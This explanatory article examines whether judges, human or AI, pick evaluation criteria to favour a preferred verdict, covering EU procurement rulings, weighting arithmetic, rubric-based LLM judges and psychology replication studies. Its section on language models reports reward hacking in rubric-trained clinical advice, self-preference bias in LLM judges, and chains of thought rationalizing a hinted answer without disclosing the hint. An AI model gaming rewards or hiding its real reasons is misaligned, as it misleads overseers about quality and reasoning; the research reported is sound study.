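# Can AI models choose evaluation criteria that favour a conclusion they already prefer?

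## What does it mean to choose the standard after the verdict?

Motivated criterion selection means choosing criteria, or deciding how much each one counts, because they support a verdict the judge already favours. A criterion is a standard for judging an answer, a person or an option, such as accuracy or brevity. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still be biased if they picked the criteria because their favourite meets them. Psychologists have looked for this bias in people, including in experiments on choosing a police chief. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers use language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to grade other models' answers and often to write the grading criteria.

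In 2004 the Greek municipality of Alexandroupolis invited bids for a land-registry and town-planning contract. It published three criteria in order of priority: the expert's experience, the firm's manpower and equipment, and its ability to finish on time. Thirteen consultancies responded. The award committee set the weights, at 60, 20 and 20 per cent, only during the evaluation, when it also decided how to measure the criteria. It measured experience by the value of past projects, with full marks above €12 million. It measured ability to finish on time by the value of the work a firm had already taken on, with fewer marks for busier firms. The top three consortia scored 78, 72 and 70. The second- and third-placed consortia argued that the winner owed its place entirely to these late decisions. In *Lianakis & Ors* (2008), the European Court of Justice ruled that an authority may not set weights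 and sub-criteria at that stage.

A committee that measured punctuality by each firm's past record could have marked just as carefully and perhaps ranked the firms differently, so the dispute before the Court was not about arithmetic. The Court did not find that the committee favoured anyone, and its ruling did not depend on such a finding.

### How the weights settle the winner

Scoring schemes like this one usually compute a weighted sum. Write sₖ(y) for the score of answer y on criterion k, and wₖ for the weight of that criterion, meaning how much it counts towards the total. The overall score is then

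S(y) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(y)

Take two answers to the same question. Answer A scores 9 on accuracy and 4 on clarity; answer B scores 5 and 7. The two weights sum to 1, so if accuracy has weight w, clarity has weight 1 − w:

S(A) = 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

S(B) = 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

A wins if 4 + 5w is greater than 7 − 2w, so the weight on accuracy, w, must be more than 3/7, or about 0.43. A judge who gives accuracy 60 per cent of the weight will pick A, and can argue that clear writing doesn't correct a mistake. A judge who gives it 30 per cent will pick B, and can argue that readers gain little from an answer they cannot follow. Either judge might be right, depending on the readers.

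| Criteria and weights | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 60%, clarity 40% | 7.0 | 5.8 | A |
| Accuracy 50%, clarity 50% | 6.5 | 6.0 | A |
| Accuracy 30%, clarity 70% | 5.5 | 6.4 | B |
| Accuracy only | 9.0 | 5.0 | A |
| Clarity only | 4.0 | 7.0 | B |
| Accuracy, clarity and brevity, one third each | 5.3 | 6.7 | B |

Dropping a criterion is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Adding one takes weight away from the others. In the last row, the judge adds brevity, on which A scores 3 and B scores 8, and A loses the lead it held under equal weights.

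If A had beaten B on both accuracy and clarity, no positive weights could have put B ahead, and a judge determined to choose B would have had to find a new criterion. Judges therefore have the most room for motivated selection when the candidates have different strengths.

A judge can also change how much each criterion counts without changing the stated weights. In 2012 the Flemish Region invited bids for a housing survey and announced that quality and price would count for 50 points each. Its committee then graded quality only as high, satisfactory or low. Three of the four bidders got "high", so price alone decided the order among them. In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the European Court of Justice observed that this procedure seemed capable of giving price decisive weight, and held that a marking scale may not alter the published weighting. The same can happen when a judge compares answers A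 and B. If the judge gives them 5 and 6 for clarity, where a judge using a wider range of marks would give 4 and 7, the weight on accuracy above which A wins falls from 3/7 to 1/5.

### Tailoring, misapplication, the pass mark and honest revision

When a judge chooses criteria to fit a verdict, the individual scores can all be correct. Misapplying a fair criterion is a different fault and is easier to catch. For example, a judge who favours B might keep the weights at 60 and 40 per cent but mark B's accuracy as 8 instead of 5. B would then win by 7.6 to 7.0, but a second marker who checked the facts would find the error. If the judge instead scored both answers correctly and then lowered the weight of accuracy to 30 per cent, the second marker would find nothing wrong.

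Moving the pass mark matters when a judge accepts or rejects candidates instead of ranking them. With equal weights, A scores 6.5 and B scores 6.0, so a pass mark of 6 admits both and a pass mark of 6.25 admits only A. As long as the same mark applies to everyone, moving it can change who is admitted but cannot put B above A.

People also revise their criteria honestly, because cases teach them things they could not have written down in advance. A teacher fifteen essays into a pile may realise that the mark scheme has no place for an argument that is original but wrong. In *LLJ Cards*, a documentation framework for automated judging, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) recommend a pilot on a small sample, in which evaluators fix ambiguous or incomplete guidelines before they score everything. They also ask evaluators to record how they selected the criteria and whether they changed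 them after tuning the judge. The European Court of Justice ruled that an authority should in principle settle its evaluation method before it opens the bids, to avoid any risk of favouritism, but may do so afterwards if it can show that it could not have done so earlier.

A criterion can also be bad without serving anyone's interest. In the Greek case, the European Court of Justice objected to the three criteria themselves, which were published before any bid arrived. It held that they measured the bidders' general fitness for the work rather than the merits of their offers.

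Telling tailoring from honest revision is harder, and the record of a single change is seldom enough. Any revision that moves the weight of accuracy past 3/7 changes the winner, whatever the reason for it. It is more useful to know whether the judge would have made the same revision if it had helped the other candidate. A judge that really learned from reading the answers that clarity matters more should reach the same conclusion when the clear answer comes from a rival. Experimenters can check this with a swap test, in which they repeat a judgment with only an irrelevant fact changed, such as the name on an answer, and see whether the standards change too. With a language model, they can also compare the criteria it writes after being told which answer won (a label-conditioned rubric) with those it writes without knowing the result. A judge also gives some evidence of honest revision, though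 weaker, if it re-marks the earlier candidates by the new standard and keeps to that standard when it next hurts the favourite.

A court can fault a late change to the criteria without proof that it altered the result. In the case behind the European Court of Justice's *European Commission v Ireland* (2010), evaluators of a translation contract had received a set of weights and begun reading the bids individually when one of them emailed to suggest different weights. At its first meeting, the committee cut the weight of qualifications and experience from 30 to 25 per cent and raised that of the proposed arrangements from 10 to 15. Ireland replied that the same firm would have won under the old weights. The Court still upheld the complaint, because the change might have disadvantaged a bidder at the time the committee made it. It rejected a separate complaint that the authority had first assigned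 weights after the closing date, partly because nothing showed that the authority had opened the envelopes by then.

That rule is a sensible way to prevent favouritism and is the reasoning behind precommitment, which means fixing the criteria before seeing the candidates or knowing which of them the criteria favour. But it does not help establish that favouritism occurred. Ireland's recalculation was relevant to that, though far from conclusive, because a change may have been meant to alter a result and failed, or may have altered one innocently.

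### Where language models come in

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An LLM judge is a large language model used to evaluate answers. It may score one answer at a time, compare two, or rank a whole list. Some judges give only an overall impression, while others use a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a good rubric as one that splits quality into explicit parts that a judge can check separately. Often another model or the judge itself writes the rubric, and it may do so before any answer exists or with the answers in view.

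Developers use scores to train models as well as to rank finished work. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and a model whose scores serve as the reward is a reward model. A program can often check answers in mathematics and computer code and supply the reward directly. Developers have turned to rubrics for tasks where this isn't possible, such as medical advice or essays. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion has a weight, an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets it, and the reward is a normalised weighted sum. This is the formula for S(y) again, with every score either 0 or 1. The paper also describes an alternative in which the judge reads the whole list, with labels of importance, and returns a single number. Because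 the judge then does the weighing itself, an outsider can no longer see how much each criterion counted.

In self-critique, a model judges its own output, either to revise it or to produce a training signal. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

The choice of criteria can change whether a model appears to have improved, even when the answers being scored are the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on clinical advice with rubric rewards. One judge then scored the same answers against two sets of criteria. On detailed criteria specific to each case, the kind that the training rewarded, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set reflecting a consensus among physicians, which includes whether an emergency referral is stated clearly, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0.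 The paper treats the result as reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Nobody had picked either set to flatter the model, but a developer who wanted to report progress could have cited the first result accurately and left out the second.

The problem in that experiment came partly from using a weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing an emergency with minor advice, such as a reminder to drink water. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this by withholding the reward for content when an answer fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the nonessential ones. In the earlier example, a rule excluding any answer that scores below 6 on accuracy would eliminate B whatever the weights. So a judge that already prefers one answer could also choose a rule for combining scores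 that favours it.

The Flemish problem also arises with automated judges, even when nobody has designed the scale badly. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher a judge scores answers that meet a criterion than answers that do not, a gap they call the criterion's gain. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, and with the model Mistral-7B as judge the gains differed widely. When the differences helped the answer that met more criteria, the totals put a pair in the right order 99.00 per cent of the time, compared with 86.44 per cent when they worked against it. On one dataset, equalising the gains reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent, partly because the rescaling magnified noise. An auditor who finds that one criterion dominates a supposedly equal rubric has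 therefore learned something useful, but has not yet shown favouritism.

### What it means for a model to prefer an answer

A judge can tailor criteria to a verdict only if it favours one, and it is not obvious what favouring a verdict means for a machine. The workable definition is behavioural. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then begin the one they chose. They treat a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and leave aside whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure. Motivated criterion selection then means that a model picks different criteria when only the outcome it favours changes, which can be tested without any claim about its intentions.

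Training is one source of such tendencies. The models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured questions that allowed a very helpful answer and avoided those that carried a risk of harm, much as one would expect from their training. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Other preferences, such as a marked dislike of real-estate work, are harder to trace to anything their developers rewarded.

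A role or a cue in the prompt (the text a user or developer gives the model) can create a preference. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that when they told a model to play an evil character, its ranking of tasks correlated slightly negatively with the ranking it gave as an ordinary assistant. Even a hint can be enough. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added a hint towards one option to multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched to the hinted option and wrote a chain of thought that defended it without mentioning the hint. This is post-hoc rationalization, which means giving reasons that justify a verdict but did not produce it. The reasons a model gives for choosing its criteria may not be the real ones either.

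The remaining source of bias is authorship. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to score its own output, or that of its model family, higher than the quality warrants. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this bias persists even when the judge has a rubric to follow.

All of this concerns which tasks and answers models favour. It does not show whether those preferences also affect which criteria models choose, and analogy with people will not settle that question. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on ten models and found that, without an assigned persona, the models did not appear to reproduce the human pattern.

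## Do people redefine merit to suit the candidate they want?

The best-known evidence that people choose criteria to suit a candidate comes from three hiring experiments by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen. They reported in *Constructed Criteria* (2005) that evaluators preferred a man for a stereotypically male job and a woman for a stereotypically female one, and justified the preference by changing their view of what the job required. Fifteen years later, a team that included Uhlmann repeated the main experiment and failed to find this pattern, and in some respects found the reverse.

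### The police chief and the women's studies professor

In the first experiment, 73 students each read about one applicant for police chief. The applicant was a man or a woman, and was either streetwise but short on formal education or well educated but short on street experience. The students rated how strongly the applicant showed various qualities and how important each quality was for doing the job well.

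Students who read about an educated man rated the importance of education at 8.27 on average, compared with 7.07 among those who read about a man without much education. Students who read about a woman did not rate education as more important when she had it. Students did not think the man was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same file. In the notation used earlier, they changed the weights wₖ but not the scores sₖ.

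A stereotype could have had a simpler effect by making a man seem tougher than a woman described in identical words. Evaluators would then have misapplied a fair criterion without tailoring the criteria to the candidate.

Students in the first experiment may simply have treated whatever the man had as the standard for everyone. To test this, Uhlmann and Cohen asked 112 students to assess applicants for a post as professor of women's studies, where the stereotype favours a woman. The students shifted their criteria towards whatever the woman had, so the shift favoured the preferred candidate rather than men in general.

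Neither experiment shows that the criteria affected the choice. The students could have settled on a candidate first and then rated the criteria to match, in which case the same person would have got the job without the ratings. A third experiment, with 117 people, tested this by having some participants rate the importance of the criteria before they learned the applicant's gender and others afterwards. Only those who rated the criteria afterwards discriminated.

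Fixing the criteria early reduced discrimination, which it should not have done if the criteria only justified a choice already made. This is the 2005 paper's best evidence that the choice of criteria contributes to discrimination. But rating criteria first may also reduce discrimination by slowing people down or by suggesting that the researchers are interested in fairness. The samples were small too. Splitting 73 students into four groups leaves about 18 in each, and averages from groups of that size vary a good deal by chance.

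### Measuring the fit between criteria and candidate

Uhlmann and Cohen also wanted a measure of bias for each individual, so they calculated, within each participant's answers, the correlation between the applicant's strengths and the importance the participant gave to them. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. If aₖ is the applicant's rating on quality k, wₖ is the importance of that quality, and ā and w̄ are the participant's averages, then

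r = Σₖ (aₖ − ā)(wₖ − w̄) / √[ Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² · Σₖ (wₖ − w̄)² ]

Suppose an evaluator rates a streetwise applicant 9 for toughness, 8 for fitness, 3 for education and 4 for administrative experience, and rates the importance of those qualities 9, 7, 5 and 7. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.83, because the applicant's strengths are mostly the qualities the evaluator calls important.

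That correlation alone doesn't show that the evaluator redefined merit, because the evaluator may have believed for years that police chiefs need to be tough. If the same evaluator had seen an educated applicant with the opposite profile (3, 4, 9 and 8), the same importance ratings would have produced a correlation of −0.83. Uhlmann and Cohen assigned the applicants at random, so evaluators with fixed opinions should produce high and low correlations about equally often, with an average near zero. If the average is clearly positive when the applicant is a man but not when the applicant is a woman, the evaluators' opinions must have changed. The index is therefore much more useful for comparing groups than for showing that an individual redefined merit.

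The correlation also doesn't show which set of ratings changed. An evaluator who thinks toughness is vital and likes the applicant might exaggerate the applicant's toughness, which would raise the correlation just as redefining merit would. Uhlmann and Cohen could rule this out only because their students saw the same traits in men and women.

Participants who bent their criteria towards the man also tended to consider themselves more objective. Finding criteria that fit a candidate may have given them what looked like an impartial case for their choice. Alternatively, people who trust their own objectivity may see less need to question a first impression. In a later paper, *I Think It, Therefore It's True* (2007), Uhlmann and Cohen tested this second explanation by prompting some participants to feel objective. These participants relied more on their sexist beliefs when judging applicants.

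### Other evidence from before the replication

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) had found much the same thing with different jobs, groups and materials. Their paper, *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, reports six studies of hiring and university admissions. Casuistry here means using plausible but misleading reasoning to defend a choice made on other grounds. In one hiring study, participants chose a manager for a construction company. One candidate had more education and another had more experience, and participants tended to value whichever of these the man had. Across the six studies, Norton and colleagues found that participants inflated the worth of their preferred candidate's qualifications, which made them appear unbiased to other people and to themselves.

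The studies covered race as well as gender, and participants sometimes favoured a group they did not belong to. This supports the interpretation of the women's studies experiment given above. People can engage in casuistry because they want to help a disadvantaged applicant or because they are prejudiced against one, so a test for it should not assume which applicant the evaluator prefers.

In *Processes in Racial Discrimination* (2002), Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner asked students to assess Black and White applicants to university. Some applicants had good school grades and test scores, some had poor grades and scores, and some did well on only one of the two. Students who scored higher on a measure of prejudice discriminated against Black applicants when the credentials conflicted. When assessing a Black applicant, they also gave more weight to whichever credential was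 weaker.

The restriction to mixed credentials fits the earlier arithmetic, in which new weights could not hurt an answer that was strong on every criterion. *The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of the psychological literature, argues more generally that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them, which conflicting credentials allow them to do.

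People also define merit to suit themselves. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, studied people's theories of success, such as what makes a good therapist or a good marriage. A tidy person may think tidiness matters a great deal out of vanity, or because they know more about how their own habits have helped them than about how other people's have. To separate these explanations, Dunning and colleagues varied the pressure on participants' self-esteem. People who played the part of a therapist gave more self-serving accounts of what the role required. In another study, participants who had just failed an intellectual task gave self-serving accounts of what makes a marriage succeed, but those who had just succeeded did not. A change in knowledge is unlikely to explain this difference, because the task taught participants nothing about marriage.

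A fair number of studies have now reached roughly the same conclusion. But they date from a period when psychologists often used small samples and journals preferred positive results. Agreement among published studies is weaker evidence when unsuccessful ones tend to go unpublished.

### The 2020 replication

The most serious test of the hiring experiments was *Creative destruction in science* (2020), by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues. They thought a replication should include measures that test rival theories as well as the original one, so that if the original fails, there is something to replace it. They combined materials from the 2005 police chief experiment and the 2007 work on objectivity, and designed the study to have much greater power to detect an effect.

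The original account predicted that evaluators would shift the criteria in favour of men. A rival account predicted that stereotypes would affect how evaluators saw the applicants but not which criteria they used. The team also considered two reasons evaluators might now favour women. Some might do so out of egalitarian conviction, which the paper calls "motivated liberalism". Others might guess what the experiment was about and try not to look sexist ("study savviness").

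| | Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005 and 2007 | Tierney and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred applicant for police chief | The man, especially among male evaluators | The woman, among male evaluators; no consistent preference among female evaluators |
| Hiring criteria overall | Shifted towards the man's credentials | No effect of the applicant's gender |
| Criteria of evaluators who felt most objective | Favoured the man | Favoured the woman |
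| Effect of prompting evaluators to feel objective | More reliance on sexist beliefs | Male evaluators rated the woman more favourably |
| Perceived traits of the applicant | No effect of gender | No overall effect of gender |

The preference for women was small. Tierney and colleagues reported it as d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with positive values favouring men. The value of d was −0.128 for male evaluators and 0.018 for female evaluators. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.128 means that a randomly chosen score for the woman would be higher than a randomly chosen score for the man about 54 times in 100. Some analyses found that female evaluators relied on stereotypes to the woman's disadvantage, but other reasonable analyses of the data did not.

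Few researchers predicted this result. The team asked 194 scientists for forecasts, and 184 of them expected male evaluators to discriminate against women. Their average forecast for male evaluators was a d of 0.357. Informed people had evidently come to believe the original finding, which is a reason to be careful with any summary of the field written before 2020.

The replication could plausibly have failed because the first result was a fluke or because the world had changed since. The original samples were small, and stereotypes about women's competence had shifted by the time of the replication. The replication also took place after the #MeToo movement had drawn attention to the mistreatment of women. Another well-known hiring experiment failed to replicate. *REVERSAL*, a post announcing a registered replication of an influential study of sexism among science faculty, reports that three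 larger experiments all found bias against men, where the original had found bias against women. These studies measured who got the better evaluation but did not test whether evaluators adjusted their criteria, so they are evidence about the direction of bias but not about its mechanism.

Tierney and colleagues thought study savviness explained their results best, followed by motivated liberalism. Participants who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour women, and so did those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. It was the men in this study who favoured female applicants. Men are more likely than women to say they fear appearing sexist, though less likely to support feminism. If savviness is the right explanation, the results reflect how people behave in experiments more than how they hire.

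The savviness account does not explain the result about criteria. It did not predict that people would adjust their criteria more when they consider themselves objective, and people who only want to look good to the researcher have no obvious reason to do so. Motivated liberalism did predict this link. But it also predicted that threatening people's self-worth, compared with affirming it, would strengthen their preference for women. Among male evaluators, the threat weakened that preference, though not enough to make them prefer the man. The team suggested that male participants might overcorrect for fear of looking sexist until a threat to their self-worth triggers a different motive, but described this idea as highly speculative.

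### Does the mechanism survive without its direction?

The claim that evaluators change their criteria to favour men for stereotypically male jobs has lost most of its support. A larger and more careful study found no overall shift, and the evaluators expected to show the largest shift showed the opposite pattern. The police chief experiment's result did not hold up, so it is not proof of how employers discriminate against women.

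The more general claim, that people fit their criteria to whichever candidate they prefer, is harder to assess because it predicts a shift only where people have a preference. Tierney's evaluators had very little preference for either sex. If half of them had tailored their criteria to favour the man and half to favour the woman, there would have been no overall shift. The lack of one is therefore weaker evidence against the general claim than against the original direction of the effect.

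People who felt objective built criteria favouring women, but it goes too far to count this as a success for the theory. The same mechanism could be at work with a different preference, since Norton and colleagues' participants also sometimes favoured an out-group. However, the team had not set out to confirm this pattern as its main result, and it was examining many effects at once (its forecasting survey alone covered 24). In a large study, some subgroup will usually lean one way or the other. And if criteria favouring either men or women confirm the theory, few results could contradict it.

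A fairer test would establish each evaluator's preference first, then check whether their criteria favour the applicant they prefer. The original police chief experiment and its replication instead varied the applicant's gender and assumed which applicant evaluators would prefer, an assumption that was wrong by 2020. With a language model, an experimenter can avoid this problem by giving the model a preference, for example by telling it which answer has already won.

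The team did not replicate the women's studies experiment or the one on precommitment, so the precommitment result is still a finding from 117 people. But the same paper also examines precommitment in a quite different setting, with a better sample.

### Parents, day care and fixing the standard first

The study used research on whether day care is as good for young children as care at home. Its design is based on a 1979 study in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people with strong views on the death penalty descriptions of research with different methods and conclusions. Participants judged the quality of the research largely by its results, finding a method sound when it supported their opinion and faulting the same method when it contradicted them. This is also a choice of criteria, because they decided what counted as good evidence after seeing which side it supported.

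Anthony Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross adapted the design in 2011 to test whether belief or desire was responsible. The two are usually hard to separate because people who believe something tend to want it to be true. The researchers therefore studied future parents who believed that home care was better for children but intended to use day care. These participants read about studies that used either random assignment, which allocates children to groups by chance, or statistical matching, which compares children with similar backgrounds. They preferred whichever method had produced the result they wanted, that day care did no harm, so desire apparently influenced their judgement more than belief did.

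Charles Ebersole repeated the experiment in 2019 with a much larger sample, which included both parents and people who hoped to become parents. He also asked some participants to commit to a view of which method was more valid before they learned what either had found. Tierney and colleagues then reanalysed his data. They registered their plan for comparing theories only after he had collected the data, though Ebersole had registered his own prediction about precommitment in advance.

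Like Lord's participants, those who had not committed themselves beforehand rejected the method and findings of studies that contradicted their beliefs. Those who had committed themselves did not, so in this experiment precommitment removed the influence of prior belief on the standard of evidence.

The influence of desire did not reappear. Conflicted parents, who believed in home care but used or expected to use day care, judged the studies by their beliefs, not their hopes. Precommitment did not reduce the influence of their hopes because there was none to reduce. Actual parents, who had already made their choice and had more to justify, reasoned no differently from people still planning a family.

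Together with the 2005 experiment, this is reasonable evidence that fixing a standard early makes it harder for people to adjust it later. The settings differ a good deal, though, and choosing between two research methods is simpler than weighing a dozen qualities in a police chief. These findings don't show whether precommitment also works on language models.

### Wanting a conclusion or expecting it

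The result for parents revives an old dispute over whether motivation or cognition explains apparent wishful thinking. As cognitive psychology gained ground in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers reinterpreted many supposed cases of wishful thinking as ordinary information processing by people with imperfect information. Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi suggested in 1982 that experiments might never settle the dispute, because an ingenious enough defender of either side could explain most results.

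In hiring, the argument that evaluators are motivated to redefine merit rested on which ratings changed. If a stereotype is just an expectation about men and women, it should change how evaluators see the applicant but not what they think the job requires. The students in 2005 saw the same traits in both sexes and changed only the criteria, so on this reasoning they must have been justifying something they wanted.

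The study of parents weakens that inference considerably, because people in it adjusted their standards to fit their beliefs, with no sign that desire was involved. An expectation could have the same effect in hiring, even if the evaluator doesn't want a particular candidate to win. Someone who assumes that men make good police chiefs, and then meets a male applicant with a degree, might conclude that good police chiefs tend to have degrees. This is poor reasoning, because one applicant who has never held the job is hardly evidence of what the job needs.

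In some cases, it is reasonable to trust a method more or less depending on its result. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that home care is better than day care, and 50 per cent sure that a certain method is sound. A sound method gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 50 per cent of the time. If a study using the method reports that day care is just as good, the probability that the method is sound falls to about 34 per cent by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the study instead reports that home care is better, the probability rises to about 60 per cent.

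By the same calculation, the unwelcome study should also reduce the reader's confidence in home care, from 80 per cent to about 63. If a second study then reports the opposite, using a different method that the reader initially trusted just as much, confidence should return to 80 per cent and no higher. The defence therefore does not cover a reader who dismisses the first study, accepts the second and ends up more certain than before. That reader has used the belief twice, first to decide which evidence is good and again when adding up the evidence that remains.

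Some evidence still supports motivation as an explanation. Dunning and colleagues changed people's theories of success by putting pressure on their self-esteem, which is difficult to explain by expectation alone. The threat in the 2020 hiring study also made male evaluators less favourable to women, as a motivational account would predict, though this affected their ratings of the applicants, not their choice of criteria. It seems likely that motivation and expectation can both change people's standards, and that the hiring experiments cannot show how much each contributes.

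The reason a language model favours an answer matters less when checking whether it chose criteria to suit that answer. The model could write a rubric that suits the answer whether its preference came from training or from a hint in the prompt. In either case, if the model picks criteria because it already expects answer A to be better, A's high score on those criteria is not independent evidence that A is better.

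## What do shifting standards and moral licensing add?

Expectations can bias a judgement even when the evaluator has no favourite and doesn't change the criteria. In the shifting standards model, which psychologist Monica Biernat developed with colleagues, people judge someone against what they expect of that person's group, so the same word can mean different things. For example, a "tall" woman may be shorter than a man nobody would call tall. Listeners usually allow for this with height, but they may not notice it with a word like "competent".

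In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), researchers describe their own findings that participants judged some women more "financially successful" than certain men, yet thought the women earned less. Participants also rated a female applicant for chief of staff as more "competent" than an identical male applicant, but thought she had objectively less skill.

A simple example can reproduce that last result, which looks contradictory. Suppose an evaluator expects men to score 60 on a skills test and women to score 50. A man and a woman submit the same file, which on its own suggests a score of 65. The evaluator doesn't fully trust the file and so averages 65 with the score expected of each person's group.

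| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Score expected of the group | 60 | 50 |
| Score the evaluator estimates | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Amount above expectation | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The evaluator thinks the man is more skilled but finds the woman more impressive. This evaluator would seem to favour the woman if asked how competent each applicant is, but might well choose the man if asked to hire one of them.

### Different thresholds for different groups

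In *Gender- and Race-Based Standards of Competence* (1997), Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz ran two studies of simulated hiring. Participants set the standards an applicant would have to reach, either to meet a minimum level of competence or to demonstrate real ability. They set lower minimum standards for women than for men, and for Black applicants than for White ones, but higher standards for demonstrating ability. An applicant from a devalued group could therefore find it easier to get onto a shortlist but harder to get the job.

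Low expectations can explain both findings. If evaluators expect little of a group, a modest performance is enough to stand out, but they will also want more evidence before they attribute a strong performance to ability instead of luck. Suppose each success is twice as likely from an able applicant as from a less able one, and the evaluator wants to be 90 per cent sure of ability. An evaluator who starts out 70 per cent sure needs two successes, while one who starts out 40 per cent sure needs four.

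Much of this evidence comes from Biernat and her collaborators, and evaluators in a simulation never have to work with the person they pick. Still, the studies describe a different bias from tailoring criteria to a favourite. An evaluator who tailors criteria gives education more weight when the favourite is educated and less when the favourite is streetwise. Under shifting standards, education can keep the same weight, but men and women need different amounts of it to earn the same description. These thresholds apply to every member of a group, including people the evaluator has never met.

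Separate thresholds can also let a lower-scoring answer pass while a higher-scoring one fails, which a common pass mark cannot do. In the earlier example, answer A scored 6.5 and answer B scored 6.0 under equal weights, so a threshold of 7 for A and 5.5 for B would reject A and admit B.

An experimenter can distinguish tailored criteria from shifting standards by varying which strengths the same applicant is given. An evaluator who tailors criteria gives more weight to whatever a favoured applicant is good at, while one whose standards shift requires different levels from different groups, whichever strengths the applicant has.

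### How good behaviour might license bias

Moral licensing is a proposed effect in which people who have behaved well become more willing to behave badly afterwards. Psychologists have offered two main explanations. In the first, moral credits, good deeds build up credit that people can use to offset bad ones. In the second, moral credentials, earlier behaviour changes how a later act looks. For example, someone who has just condemned sexism may prefer a man for a job and see that preference as a judgement about the job. Credentials are more relevant to the choice of criteria, because they make a doubtful choice seem fair.

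Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported the best-known evidence for credentials in 2001. In their first experiment, participants who had a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In the second, some participants could first choose a woman or an African American for a job that carried no stereotype. They were then more likely to reject a member of the same group for a job that stereotypically suited the majority. In the third, credentials made people more willing to express a politically incorrect attitude even to an audience that did not know about the credentials, which suggested that they were reassuring themselves and not just managing their reputations.

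These experiments measured preferences, not the weight participants gave each criterion. They can therefore show that a fair statement makes a biased choice easier, but not that it does so by changing the criteria. The finding resembles Uhlmann and Cohen's claim that people who feel objective rely more on their biases, but it has also been difficult to replicate.

### The replication record

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, put the original effect at d = 0.87, on the same scale as the 2020 hiring replication's results. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen participant with credentials would show more bias than one without them about 73% of the time.

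Ebersole and his colleagues (2016) repeated the first experiment with 3,134 people as part of Many Labs 3, a project that ran the same studies at about 20 sites. They had planned to test whether credentials mattered more for some participants than for others, and found no sign of such an interaction. They did find a small overall difference between people with and without credentials (d = 0.15), which lowers the earlier figure of 73 times in 100 to 54. The team added this comparison only after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but with so many participants the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It was statistically significant in only about one in seven of the samples, roughly what a real effect of this size would produce with 150 people at each site.

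For a while, reviews of the literature were more encouraging. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 results and estimated an average effect of 0.31, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. In 2017, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch estimated an effect of 0.32 from 106 results. They calculated that it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make the effect statistically insignificant.

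Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the 2017 data. They corrected some errors, including an effect of about 0.5 recorded in that data as more than 3. They also merged results from the same participants, which left 76 results averaging 0.27. They rejected the calculation about 4,531 missing studies because it assumes that unpublished results average zero. If there is no real effect and journals prefer positive results, the unpublished results should on average be negative.

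Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first uses the fact that small studies are less precise. If researchers publish small studies mainly when they find something, the least precise studies will tend to report the largest effects. The method fits a line through the results,

dᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × SEᵢ

where dᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error, a measure of imprecision. The intercept b₀ is the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. It came to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second method estimates how much less likely studies without significant results are to appear in the literature, and adjusts the average accordingly. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high.

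Ferguson and colleagues point out that the earlier reviews also left out many relevant studies, because they included only those whose authors had predicted licensing. Research on the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, uses much the same design and finds the reverse. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results from 31,242 participants. The average effect was −0.44 in foot-in-the-door studies of helping and giving, and 0.11 in the other studies. A negative value means that good behaviour led to more good behaviour. Licensing was somewhat stronger, at 0.25, in studies that measured whether people did something bad, such as cheating, rather than whether they did less good.

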